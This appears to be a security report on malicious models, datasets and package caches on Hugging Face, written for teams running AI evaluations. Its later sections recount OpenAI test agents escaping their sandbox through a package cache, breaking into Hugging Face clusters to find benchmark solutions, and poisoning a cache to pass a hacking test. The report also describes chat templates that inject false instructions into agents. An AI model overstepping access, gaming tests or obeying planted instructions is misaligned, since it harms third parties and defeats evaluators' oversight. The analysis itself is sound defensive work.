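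*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two models whose chat templates became malicious within days of upload. An account called Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November 2026, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). Each file already had a Windows program hidden at its end, in a part that loading software doesn't read, but the chat templates were harmless. On 26 November the account replaced both templates with ones that made the models output a request to run a command that would start the hidden program. An engineer who read a model's template on the 25th and downloaded that model by name on the 27th would have received a template that nobody on the team had seen.

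The account itself can also change hands. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that when someone deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register its name again and upload models under the old names. They work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. What users notice depends on what the original owner did first:

| What the original owner did | What users see before a takeover | What they get after it |
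|---|---|---|
| Deleted the account and its models | An error, because the model is gone | A stranger's model |
| Moved the models to a new account, then deleted the old one | Nothing, because Hugging Face redirects them | A stranger's model, because the redirect no longer works |

In the second case nothing stops working, so nobody has a reason to investigate. Companies that merge or rebrand could easily create this situation without realising it.

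Saraf and Balassiano tested the method on two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. On Google's Vertex AI, they looked for models whose original account no longer existed, registered one of the account names, and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to them. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained control of the container that ran it. The container had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The method also worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They don't describe an attack by anyone else.

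Google now checks daily for models whose account has disappeared and blocks their deployment. That protects Vertex AI customers but not people who download from the hub directly. Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of GitHub projects that referred to models whose names anyone could claim, sometimes in default settings or example code. Old benchmark code could have the same problem, for instance if it names a small model to grade answers and nobody has checked that name for years.

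Requesting a commit hash prevents most of this. If the new owner's repository doesn't contain that commit, the download fails, which alerts the team to the change. Saraf and Balassiano recommend this, along with keeping a checked copy in storage the team controls. Neither measure helps if the team picks the wrong repository to begin with.

Sometimes a program contacts the hub when its user meant to load a folder on the same machine. The function `from_pretrained` accepts either a local path or the name of a model on the hub, and a two-part path such as `checkpoints/some-model` looks the same as an account and model name. If the folder is missing, perhaps because a training run crashed before saving it, the library may look for the name on the hub, where the account `checkpoints` could belong to anyone. Checkmarx, which sells tools for checking software, calls this "Model Confusion". Its researchers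 claimed several likely account names and reported them to Hugging Face. Users can prevent the mistake by setting `local_files_only=True`.

### The false OpenAI repository

An attacker who can't take over a trusted name can imitate one. In May 2026, a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` copied the description of Privacy Filter, a real OpenAI model, almost word for word, but its README added an instruction to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed without any message.

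*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an attack discovered by the report's publisher, HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems. Users ran the repository's script themselves, so the attack didn't exploit a flaw or need `trust_remote_code`. The script took its commands from an outside web page, so the attacker could change what it did without changing the repository, even for users who had pinned the commit hash.

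HiddenLayer then searched its records of Hugging Face for related accounts. It found six more repositories, all uploaded on 24 April from one account, with a nearly identical script that contacted the same page. This kind of search works well for finding copies of known malware, but it can't find an attacker who has written something new.

The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked machine-generated. The names are strong evidence of fake likes but only indirect evidence of fake downloads, though anyone willing to create hundreds of accounts could also have automated the downloads. Pluto Security cites the 244,000 downloads as proof of how far a clumsy attack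 can spread, but HiddenLayer's reading is more convincing because it examined the accounts.

### Copies of Qwen2 and an AI agent's uploads

Two more sets of malicious uploads became public that autumn. Antipov (2026), *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, a Russian news report from October, covers fake copies of Qwen2, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The report cites research by Pluto Security on the copies, which mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. One of the most popular copies contained no neural network.

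A cryptocurrency miner could spoil an evaluation by competing with the tested model for processing time. Tasks with a time limit might fail for that reason alone.

In November, JFrog found malicious models that an AI agent had built and uploaded. According to ThreatRoundup's account of JFrog's research, the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and published a fake version of a small Llama model on 24 November. The files contained a credential-stealing program, which ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after the upload and sent the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face, where JFrog could read them.

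Five hours later, the same account was back under a new name with the model that had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The program also sent stolen data out through Hugging Face. Many teams might consider a firewall strict if it blocks every outside site except the hub, but such a firewall would have let the data through.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no sign that the program had sent back data from a real victim.

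### The November scan of 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and reported five malicious ones. This low rate, about one in 650,000, includes only malicious repositories that the scan could detect.

Düzgün's scanner, gguf-radar, looks for chat templates with hidden instructions and for extra data in GGUF files, without running the files. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) says the scan covered 572,184 templates, and Faisal puts the number of repositories with GGUF files at 226,310. Finding nothing in the other repositories doesn't show that they were safe, because a scanner for templates and GGUF files is the wrong tool for finding a Python file that steals keys, a dangerous pickle file, or a README that tells users to run malware.

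Ali and Case's study of recent uploads, described in the previous section, found 41 malicious models among 105,000. At that rate, 3.27 million repositories would include about 1,300 malicious ones. This isn't a good estimate of the true number either, because the sample was recent and Hugging Face removes malicious repositories when it learns of them. But a gap this wide suggests that the two counts cover different things.

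The date of a scan also matters. Hugging Face removed the false OpenAI repository in May and disabled the agent's uploads on 24 November, so a scan on 26 November would have missed both, even with a perfect detector.

Three of the five models came from an account called timdedid and targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained a common English phrase, the template added a false system instruction for an agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Loading the models or chatting with them in a program that couldn't run commands did no harm.

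Evaluations of coding ability routinely give the tested model a command line. In the invented example, the model's commands run in the sandbox, so the script would have either run there or failed because it was written for Windows. Even a failed attempt could distort the result, because the team would be measuring how the model behaves with an attacker's instructions in its prompt, and might attribute to the model behavior that the template caused.

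This kind of attack can also work outside GGUF, because models in safetensors format have chat templates too, usually in a separate file. ThreatRoundup advises teams to supply a template they have reviewed instead of using the one that comes with the model.

### Why downloads are not victims

The headline of Düzgün's report mentions more than 2,400 victims, but in the text he reports 2,428 downloads and explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of people who lost anything is probably far lower.

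| Malicious upload | Published count | What still had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| False OpenAI repository | About 244,000 downloads, probably inflated | The user ran the script on Windows |
| Agent-made models | 13 repositories | For at least one route, the user loaded the model with `trust_remote_code=True` |
| Two Mir2k models | 1,946 downloads | The user pasted the model's command into a Windows command line |
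| Three timdedid models | 482 downloads | An agent with a Windows command line obeyed the false instruction |

Many of the 1,946 Mir2k downloads may have happened before 26 November, when the account added the harmful templates. Anyone who downloaded the model before then received the hidden program but nothing that would start it. As with LiteLLM, automated systems can inflate the count, and so can researchers, who have to download a malicious model to investigate it.

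Download counts can also understate the damage. A team that downloads a model once and copies it to eight hosts adds one to the count but exposes eight machines. Copies on other sites have separate counts. When Faisal reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled the five models, a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

JFrog's evidence is better than a download count because it concerns what the malware sent back. It was available only because the agent's program delivered the stolen data through Hugging Face. Most attackers use their own servers, so outsiders usually have only the download count.

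## Datasets, and what a hub runs on uploaded files

Unlike the malicious models in the previous section, a malicious dataset can do damage before anyone downloads it, because Hugging Face opens uploaded datasets on its own servers to prepare previews. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used such uploads to run code on those servers, and from there got into several of Hugging Face's internal clusters. The weaknesses they used also matter to a team that loads a stranger's dataset on its own host.

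### How loading a dataset can run code

Most datasets are tables. In the invented example, each record might hold a task's number, its description and the name of its container image. Two common formats are JSON, which is plain text, and Parquet, which stores the table compactly, column by column. Both formats store named values and have no instruction for calling a function.

The program that reads the file can still have a bug. PyArrow, a library that many Python programs use to read Parquet, let a file define its own column types and stored those definitions as pickle. Reading a malicious Parquet file with version 14.0.0 or earlier could therefore run code (CVE-2023-47248). Version 14.0.1 fixed this in November 2023. The flaw was in PyArrow's addition to the format, so users could keep using Parquet after updating PyArrow.

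The risk grows when a dataset also tells the loading program how to find or rebuild the data:

| Part of the dataset | Why authors use it | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Loading script | To fetch and rearrange data in unusual formats | Run any Python code |
| Template in a configuration file | To generate a long list of file addresses | Run code, if the program doesn't restrict the template language |
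| Reference to another file | To spread a large dataset over several files | Make the program open private files |

A loading script is a Python program in the dataset's repository. If the records are in forty archives on a university's website, the author can write a script that downloads them, extracts the records and returns a table. The script runs with the permissions of whoever loads the dataset, like the remote code that comes with some models.

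A dataset can also run code through a template for its file addresses. If a dataset has 1,000 parts whose addresses differ only in a number, the author can write the address once, with a placeholder for the number, and the loading program produces all 1,000. Some programs fill in the number with Jinja, and unless they restrict it, a malicious placeholder can run code, as it can in a chat template.

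Jinja's sandboxed mode is meant to prevent that, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1471* describes a bypass that Jinja 3.1.6 fixed. A program that only needs to insert numbers would be safer without a template language.

### The end of loading scripts

For years `datasets`, Hugging Face's library for loading datasets, ran loading scripts without asking. The company withdrew them in stages:

| Version of `datasets` | From | What happens to a loading script |
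|---|---|---|
| Before 2.16 | | It runs automatically |
| 2.16 to 2.19 | December 2023 | It runs with a warning, unless the user refuses |
| 2.20 to 3.x | June 2024 | It runs only with the user's permission |
| 4.0 and later | July 2025 | The library stops with an error |

Attackers had already used scripts by then. *Models Are Codes*, a study cited in trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, monitored more than 176,000 datasets and 705,000 models on the hub. The study found nine malicious loading scripts and 91 malicious models, or about one dataset in 20,000 and one model in 7,700. The rate among datasets that had a script must have been higher, since many had none.

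The removal also broke legitimate datasets, such as CoNLL-2003, an old collection of news sentences in which people have marked the names. In the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user reports the new error, and a reply suggests loading a script-free copy from another account. A reply in *Dataset scripts are no longer supported* recommends installing a version of the library below 4.0.0.

Both suggestions work, but each has a drawback. Using a copy means trusting another publisher. For CoNLL-2003, the account belongs to one of the library's maintainers, but a copy of a more obscure dataset could come from anyone, so a team should compare some of the records with the original. Going back to the newest version below 4.0 allows scripts to run again, but that version still requires permission first, which limits the danger.

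An old benchmark is a bigger worry because its installation instructions may pin `datasets` to a version from 2023, which runs the dataset's script without confirmation. As with a pickle model, a team could convert the dataset once on a separate machine and load only the Parquet copy on its hosts.

### Files that point to other files

HDF5 is a format for large scientific arrays. An HDF5 file normally describes an array, such as a million temperatures, and gives the position in the same file where the numbers begin. With a feature called external raw storage, it can name a different file instead. The program reading the array then opens that file with its own permissions and returns the bytes as if they were temperatures.

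This is convenient when a laboratory keeps its measurements on one large disk. But a stranger who makes an HDF5 file also chooses which other file the program opens, and could choose one that holds passwords. The director of the HDF Group, which maintains the format, advises in *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* (Heber, 2026) that programs accepting strangers' files should reject external storage unless they need it and run with access to as few files as possible. He urges the same caution with links to other files, virtual datasets (which assemble an array from several files) and plugins that HDF5 loads as it reads.

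On an evaluation host, the private bytes would at first reach only the team that already owns them. The team could then leak them through a flaw in Hugging Face's own library. Some datasets consist of a folder of images or recordings and a table of their file names. The library did not check those names properly, so a name could point outside the folder to any file the user can read. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026), the library then embeds the file's contents when the user saves the dataset or uploads it to the hub. An engineer who cleaned up and republished a public dataset could publish a private key along with it.

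OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 6.9 out of 10 and lists versions through 5.0.0 as affected. A team that stays below 4.0 to keep using its loading scripts therefore still has this flaw. The same versions have a second flaw in how they unpack archives. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-65010* (2026), an attacker can exploit it only if they can already place links on the machine, so it matters mainly where several people share a machine.

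### Why a hub opens what users upload

A hub that only stored files would have little reason to open them. Hugging Face offers more than storage, and most of its extra services involve reading or running what users upload:

| Service | What the hub does with an upload | Is the uploader's code supposed to run? |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset preview | Opens the files and shows the first rows | No |
| Conversion | Reads the records and saves them as Parquet | No |
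| Hosted inference | Loads a model and answers visitors' requests with it | Only if the model comes with code |
| Spaces | Builds and runs an app for the user | Yes |

A preview lets people see whether a dataset suits them before they download 200 gigabytes, and a common format lets other tools work with many datasets in the same way. DuckDB (2026), the team behind a database program, describes how its users can query files on the hub without downloading the dataset first.

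Anyone with an account can upload a malicious file to these services. Hugging Face faced this problem long before 2026. In the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, its staff explain that they had to switch off the preview for datasets with loading scripts because "some people were abusing it".

### The two flaws in the July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. They had reached the internet through the test environment's package cache, which the next section covers. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the test's solutions and went looking for them. They uploaded datasets using access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one agent found 14 such tokens in a single public dataset.

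Hugging Face has described the way in differently at different times. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that a malicious dataset had run code in two ways, through "a remote-code dataset loader" and through a template in a dataset's configuration. On 27 July the company published a fuller reconstruction, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces, corrects the first of these:

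| Flaw | Notice of 16 July | Timeline of 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| First | A dataset loader ran remote code | HDF5 external storage returned the contents of local files |
| Second | A template in a dataset's configuration ran code | The same, with Jinja as the template language |

The first flaw gave the agents the worker's secrets and source code (a worker here is a container that processes datasets), but only the template flaw let them run commands. Elastic, which sells security software, reads the later timeline the same way and notes that both flaws involved the same loading program.

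The timeline describes an attack that needed no loading script, so a hub that had removed every script could still have lost its secrets through a data file. After the first notice, it had been reasonable to suspect leftover scripts. trackr.live pointed out that removing scripts from the library did not prove that Hugging Face's servers had stopped running them, which was fair on the evidence then available.

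According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology company noze, Hugging Face's loader checked remote addresses against a list of permitted ones as a defence, but the list did not cover paths on the worker itself.

The HDF Group objects to the phrase "HDF5 vulnerability", which a speaker used at the Black Hat security conference. The group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* argues that external storage is a documented feature and that the fault lay in a service that let strangers use it. This is right about external storage, and Hugging Face repaired its own software, not the HDF5 library. However, OpenAI also reports a separate HDF5 technique that made a worker return a piece of neighbouring memory. No format documents that as a feature, so some program mishandled the file, though OpenAI doesn't identify which.

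The HDF Group accepts that documentation alone is not enough. In *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, it asks developers which features a special mode for untrusted files should permit, reject or allow only with explicit approval.

### From one worker to several clusters

A preview worker's job is to show a few rows of a table. By OpenAI's account, the agents went from running code in one such worker to administrator-level access on several clusters in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 workers and gained root access to at least one of the machines hosting them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* calls the 41 "production servers", which probably overstates the number of machines, because several workers can share one. According to noze's summary, the agents' programs ran on eleven machines.

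Most of this movement relied on stolen credentials. noze blames three ordinary mistakes. A misconfigured shared account had administrator rights over several clusters. A key for signing identity tokens was stored where a compromised program could read it, so the agents could make their own valid tokens. A key to the company's private network was also stored where programs ran. These mistakes, though unrelated to datasets, determined how much damage a flaw in dataset previews could do.

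The two companies, which worked from different logs, describe the result a little differently. noze reports administrator rights on several clusters from the one shared account. OpenAI reports administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster, which it also calls read-only, and a container with high privileges in a second cluster. In both reports, workers for previews could reach systems unrelated to previews.

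News reports often put the attack at about 17,600 actions, the number Hugging Face recovered from logs. Hugging Face had first reported more than 17,000 events. The count covers 9 to 13 July and includes the agents' earlier work on other companies' machines. By noze's daily figures, about 12,700 of the actions took place on or after 11 July, when the agents were inside Hugging Face, including 7,677 on the 11th alone.

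### What the agents reached and what Hugging Face found intact

The only customer content that Hugging Face says the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. That number describes customers' losses and not the reach of the intrusion:

| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents did | What investigators found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
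| Customer datasets | Accessed five | No other customer datasets affected |
| Records of searches | Read some operational data | No sign of bulk copying from the internal database |
| Private source code | Downloaded four repositories and gained write access | One draft change, never merged |
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | | No evidence of tampering |
| Published images and packages | | Contents match the expected digests |

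The agents also used public datasets on the hub to pass commands to the workers and collect results. Some of the private data they took, including one benchmark archive they had encrypted and split, also passed through public datasets.

The accounts conflict on the source code. noze writes that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. OpenAI writes that its agents modified a private repository and proposed the change as a draft, which started an automated build that ran a small program and made an outside connection. Someone then closed the proposal and deleted the branch. OpenAI's account is more specific, and the two are consistent if Hugging Face's review described what remained in the repositories afterwards. No release included the change, but the agents' code ran in Hugging Face's build system.

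Hugging Face concluded from its own investigation that public models were untouched. The matching digests are good evidence that the images and packages were untouched too. A team that has a copy of a model from before 11 July can check it independently by comparing its hash with that of the current copy.

The outcome also depended partly on what the agents were trying to do. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. An intruder trying to plant a malicious model would have spent those days differently, though it is uncertain whether the access would have been enough to succeed.

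### Detection and repairs

Several of Hugging Face's security tools reacted during the attack, but noze reports that nobody connected the signals in time because the system did not raise their priority as it should have. The intrusion also ran over a weekend. An automated system that uses a language model to sort alerts eventually identified the intrusion.

Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but these refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, so revoking only those would have left the rest valid.

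Hugging Face closed both routes through the dataset loader and rebuilt the compromised machines. It replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and tightened the rules on which containers its clusters will start. Serious alerts now page an engineer within minutes, any day of the week. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens.

Closing the two routes prevents a repeat of this attack, but the dataset loader will have other flaws, as any program that reads so many formats does. The changes to credentials and clusters should therefore matter more in the long run, because they limit what an attacker can do with the next flaw in a worker.

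### What Wiz found in 2024

Wiz had shown a similar path two years earlier, in research done with Hugging Face's cooperation and published in April 2024. Its researchers uploaded a pickle-format model containing their own code and asked the hosted inference service to run it. When the service loaded the model, the researchers gained control of a container in a cluster that many customers shared. From the container, they obtained the host machine's credentials and used them to extend their access to the cluster.

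In a second test, Wiz used Spaces, which exists to run users' code. The build process could reach an internal registry of container images that other customers' apps also depended on, and overly broad permissions would have let an attacker replace those images. This would have been worse than reading five datasets, because customers' apps would have run the attacker's code. Hugging Face fixed the problems before Wiz published them.

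Soon afterwards, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to Spaces secrets, the passwords and tokens that users store for their apps, according to *It’s official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024). This intrusion was separate from Wiz's research.

The 2024 and 2026 cases are most alike in the step from a container to the machine that runs it. A cloud machine can get its credentials from a metadata service, which the cloud provider runs at an internal address, and a container that can reach that address may get them too. In 2024, Wiz recommended that operators block containers from reaching the metadata service. According to noze, workers in the dataset service could still reach the metadata service in July 2026, and Hugging Face blocked access across the cluster only after the intrusion.

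## Caches that fetch from outside on a workload's behalf

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face worked in sandboxes without a direct internet connection, but they could install packages through a cache on OpenAI's network, and the cache could contact the internet. Teams set up test machines this way because a cache saves a lot of downloading and seems safer than giving every sandbox an open connection. It is safer only if the cache does only what its operators intend.

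### An image request, step by step

Harbor is an open-source registry program that can also act as a pull-through cache. Harbor's *Configure Proxy Cache* describes how it handles a request. Suppose one of the eight machines in the invented example requests the image for task 17:

1. **Authentication.** Harbor checks that the machine's account may use the part of the server that holds the cache.
2. **Lookup.** Harbor searches its own storage for the image.
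3. **Outside fetch.** If it has no copy, it downloads the image from the outside registry, with a stored login if the registry requires one.
4. **Storage.** It keeps a copy for later requests.
5. **Reply.** It sends the image to the machine as if the image had been there all along.

When a second machine requests the same image, Harbor has a copy but first asks the outside registry whether the image has changed:

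| What Harbor learns from the outside registry | What the machine receives |
|---|---|
| The image is the same | The stored copy |
| There is a newer image | The newer image, which Harbor also stores |
| The registry doesn't answer | The stored copy |
| The image no longer exists | Nothing |

An evaluation can therefore continue while the outside registry is down, but it stops if the publisher deletes the image. That helps if the image was malicious but is annoying if the publisher merely closed an old account.

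Distribution's registry program follows nearly the same steps. Docker adds that a single cache of this type fetches an image only once, even if several machines request it at the same time. A group of caches that share one store may fetch it more than once.

A cache sometimes passes on an image without storing it. Harbor stores an image only if the client sends its requests in a certain order, according to Broadcom's *Images pulled via Docker Proxy Cache do not appear in Harbor*. The download still succeeds, so the user has no reason to notice that the next machine will have to download the image from outside again.

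### How package caches differ

JFrog's Artifactory and Sonatype's Nexus do the same job for packages, but fetching a package usually takes two requests. pip first requests the list of files available for a package such as pytest. The cache fetches that list from PyPI, typically rewrites the links to point back to the cache, and stores the result for a while. pip then chooses a version and requests the file, which the cache also fetches and stores. An attacker can therefore do harm by changing either the file or the list.

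A package cache also tends to be a bigger program than a container image cache. Distribution's cache handles only container images and, according to the project, only one outside registry at a time. Artifactory serves packages for Python, JavaScript, Java, Rust, PHP and many other systems, each with its own rules for lists, links and logins. More code usually means more flaws, and a flaw in the code for one language can expose a server that people use mainly for another.

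### What a cache saves

If the eight machines each download all 500 task images directly from the outside registry, they make 4,000 downloads. With a cache, the total falls to 500, because the cache downloads each image when the first machine requests it and gives the other seven the stored copy. The 150 host packages likewise need 150 outside downloads instead of 1,200.

The difference matters most on Docker Hub, which limits downloads to 100 images every six hours from one internet address without a login, or 200 with a free account. Paying customers have no such limit.

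| Login | Limit per six hours | Time for 4,000 downloads | Time for 500 downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 240 hours | 30 hours |
| Free account | 200 | 120 hours | 15 hours |
| Paid account | None | No waiting | No waiting |

These times assume a steady rate. The first allowance is available at once, so the last image could arrive up to six hours earlier.

The first row also assumes that the eight machines share one public address, as machines in the same office often do. Updatecli's *docker hub rate limit* points out that everyone behind such an address draws on the same allowance of 100. If each machine had its own address, it could download its 500 images in 30 hours without a cache, and the cache would save no time.

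A paid account removes the wait with or without a cache, so a team with a paid account needs another reason to run a cache, such as to keep working when Docker Hub is down or to avoid transferring the same data eight times. Docker also reserves the right to slow down or charge accounts that transfer excessive data. Heavy traffic from a single address can trigger a separate abuse limit even if the user has logged in, and a cache sends all its traffic from one address.

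The total of 500 is a best case for the first run. If the tags haven't changed by the second run, it needs no new downloads, and Harbor's checks don't count towards the Docker Hub limit. But caches delete old content. Harbor sets a seven-day retention policy by default, and Distribution's example configuration also keeps images for seven days. A team that repeats the benchmark a month later may have to download all 500 images again.

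A team can also avoid most of the 4,000 downloads by dividing the tasks among the machines, so that each image goes to only one of them. The first run then needs 500 downloads with or without a cache, and the cache helps only with later runs.

### The cache as part of the sandbox's boundary

If a firewall blocks all traffic from the sandbox except requests to the cache, the model's isolation depends on the code in the cache that decides which outside addresses to contact. A model that can exploit a flaw in that code can reach the internet through the cache, even though a network diagram would show the sandbox with no internet access. The firewall doesn't prevent this, because the team has approved both the connection from the sandbox to the cache and the one from the cache to the internet.

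A sandbox with unrestricted access to PyPI might publish packages as well as install them. A cache that only downloads prevents this as long as it works properly. Sonatype, which sells such a server, recommends fetching through one as best practice because the operator can control which sources a company's builds use. The advice is reasonable for a company whose developers aren't trying to attack it, but a model being tested may well try, especially if the test measures hacking.

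### The Artifactory advisories

JFrog published 43 security advisories for Artifactory between 27 July and 28 August 2026: 13 on the first day, 25 on 12 August, four on 25 August and one on the last day. It rated one flaw critical, 17 high, 23 medium and two low. By JFrog's own labels for the type of weakness, they fall into seven groups:

| Weakness | Advisories | Example of what could happen |
|---|---|---|
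| Permission checks | 18 | A user reads details of packages in a private repository |
| Login, signature and session checks | 8 | Someone without an account becomes an administrator |
| Forged outside requests | 6 | The cache contacts an address that the client chose |
| File paths | 4 | A user writes files outside the intended directory |
| Exposed secrets | 3 | A user reads secrets from another repository's builds |
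| Cache integrity | 2 | An outsider gets an untrusted package into the cache |
| Unsafe deserialization | 2 | A user with few rights runs code on the server |

### Forged outside requests

The operator expects the cache to contact PyPI or Docker Hub, but in server-side request forgery, a client makes it send a request somewhere else. Because a cache sends requests as part of its normal operation, the forged request differs from a normal one mainly in who chose the address.

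The cache can send the request to the internet or to other machines on the team's network. Internal services often accept connections from the cache that they would refuse from a sandbox, and JFrog warns in its advisory for CVE-2026-65618 that the flaw could expose these services.

The damage depends partly on whether the cache returns the reply to the client. In two of the six flaws, Artifactory could do so, which would give a sandbox something close to a two-way internet connection. Otherwise, the client can't read web pages through the cache, but it may still be able to send data out in the request.

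Five of the six flaws each involve support for one type of repository: Terraform and Ansible (tools for setting up servers), Cargo (the package installer for the Rust language), CocoaPods (for Apple software) and version-control systems. The team in the example needs only Python packages and container images. If it had never set up the other types, it would probably have avoided those five flaws, but not the sixth.

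### Poisoned cache entries

A poisoned entry is a stored copy that differs from what the outside source published. It can do more damage than a single bad download because the cache serves it to every later client that requests the same name.

In a normal file store, only clients with write permission can add files. A pull-through cache adds a file whenever somebody reads something new, so even a client that can only read influences what the cache stores. JFrog recognised this in its advice on CVE-2024-6915, an earlier poisoning flaw that it rated critical. It told operators who couldn't update to disable anonymous access or remove anonymous users' permission to add to the cache. According to GitHub Security Lab (2024), which found the flaw, it affected only servers with at least one proxy repository, meaning those that acted as pull-through caches.

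In the invented example, the hosts and the sandboxes use the same cache. If the tested model could poison the cache's copy of pytest, the next host to install pytest would run the model's code outside the sandbox, with access to the host's keys. A hash-locked package list would stop this attack, and pulling by digest would stop the same attack on an image.

OpenAI's agents came close to this in July 2026. They got Artifactory to store their own image under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a hacking benchmark. The agents were trying to get the test's target machine to run their image so they could complete the task. Success achieved that way would not have measured their skill. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job downloaded or ran the image.

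JFrog lists the flaw behind this, CVE-2026-66384, as a medium-severity problem with file paths, so the two entries under cache integrity in the table understate how many of the flaws could poison a cache. The description mentions writing data outside the intended cache path "under specific remote-repository conditions", which is little indication of the possible effect. A team that updates only for high and critical flaws might have delayed this fix.

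### Permission and login checks

Ten of the 18 flaws in permission checks only expose information, such as the names and versions of private packages. This may not matter much to a team whose cache holds only copies of public files, but it matters a lot if the same server stores a benchmark's hidden tests, because a model that can read them can pass without solving the tasks. The other eight let a user change or delete things or gain extra rights, and one of them could give an ordinary user temporary administrator access to the whole platform.

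Many of the 43 flaws require an account on the server, which generally lowers their severity ratings. The lower ratings make sense for a company worried about outsiders, but an evaluation team may give every sandbox an account so that the model can install packages, in which case the requirement offers no protection.

The one critical flaw, CVE-2026-82329, doesn't require an account. Under the default configuration, it may let anyone who can reach the server over the network become an administrator. JFrog published it on 28 August, after three rounds of fixes. To get every fix, a team on the newest series had to install versions 7.161.15, 7.161.16, 7.161.19 and 7.161.20 within 33 days. JFrog updated its cloud service itself, so only customers who run their own server had to install the updates.

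### Unsafe deserialization

Package caches can have the same weakness as programs that load pickle files, because the server may deserialize data from a client or publisher to list or check a package. JFrog warns in its advisory for CVE-2026-65617 that a user with limited privileges could run code this way in the part of Artifactory that handles packages. The second deserialization flaw of that summer is harder to exploit because the attacker must first be able to change stored session data.

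Code that runs on the cache can use its internet connection, read its stored logins and change any file it serves, so a single flaw of this type can have most of the effects described above.

The attack can also arrive in a package from outside. GitHub's *Attacks on Maven proxy repositories* describes how specially made Java packages could poison the stored copies in both Nexus and Artifactory, or run code on the server without a login. Artifactory's long list of advisories is therefore no reason to assume a competing product is safe.

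### Why so many flaws appeared at once

JFrog's list contains only 20 advisories from December 2021 to January 2026, about five a year, followed by 43 in five weeks. Only one appeared between August 2024 and July 2026.

Artifactory can't have become that much worse in a month. Most of the 43 advisories list all versions before the corrected one as affected, which suggests that the flaws had been there for years, although a company may write this without testing every old version. The difference was that people and models were looking harder. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) credits OpenAI's models with finding previously unknown flaws and calls AI models "extraordinary zero-day discovery engines". It also reports that the events leading to the Hugging Face intrusion took 3 million GPU hours, or more than 340 years on a single graphics processor. Few companies could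 have paid for a search on that scale, and probably none would have deliberately aimed one at a package cache.

Some of the flaws were probably new. Seven of the 43 advisories list only versions from the two newest series, so recent changes to the program may have introduced the flaws they describe.

The timing of JFrog's announcements also explains part of the surge. JFrog assigns its own vulnerability numbers and chooses when to publish them, and some of the flaws it announced that summer already had fixes. Version 7.133.6 fixed CVE-2026-65618, for example, while other flaws announced the same day required version 7.133.27. The dates show when JFrog told the public, which can be well after a flaw was found or fixed.

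For the same reasons, different counts of the flaws can all be correct:

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Unknown flaws in the cache, in OpenAI's first account | 1 |
| Advisories of 27 July known to credit OpenAI researchers | At least 3 |
| Advisories of 27 July rated high | 8 |
| Advisories of 27 July fixed in version 7.161.15 | 9 |
| All advisories of 27 July | 13 |
| All advisories from 27 July to 28 August | 43 |

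A count of eight or nine probably covers only part of the first day's batch. The first two rows come from *JFrog Confirms Zero Day Attack Involving OpenAI Models*, a press report that questioned why OpenAI mentioned one flaw and JFrog mentioned several. OpenAI's later technical report describes several separate flaws in Artifactory, which supports JFrog's account. None of the counts in the table is the number of flaws the agents used.

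### Shared credentials

A well-written cache can still be dangerous if too many people or jobs share the same login. If a team stores a senior engineer's login in the cache, every sandbox that uses the cache gets that engineer's read access. Harbor recommends storing an account with as few permissions as possible.

The stored login can also leak. When a registry requires a login, its reply includes the address where the client should get an access token. Distribution's cache used to accept any address, so a hostile registry, or someone who could alter the traffic in transit, could make the cache send its username and password to a server of their choice. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-33540* (2026) lists 3.1.0 as the fixed version.

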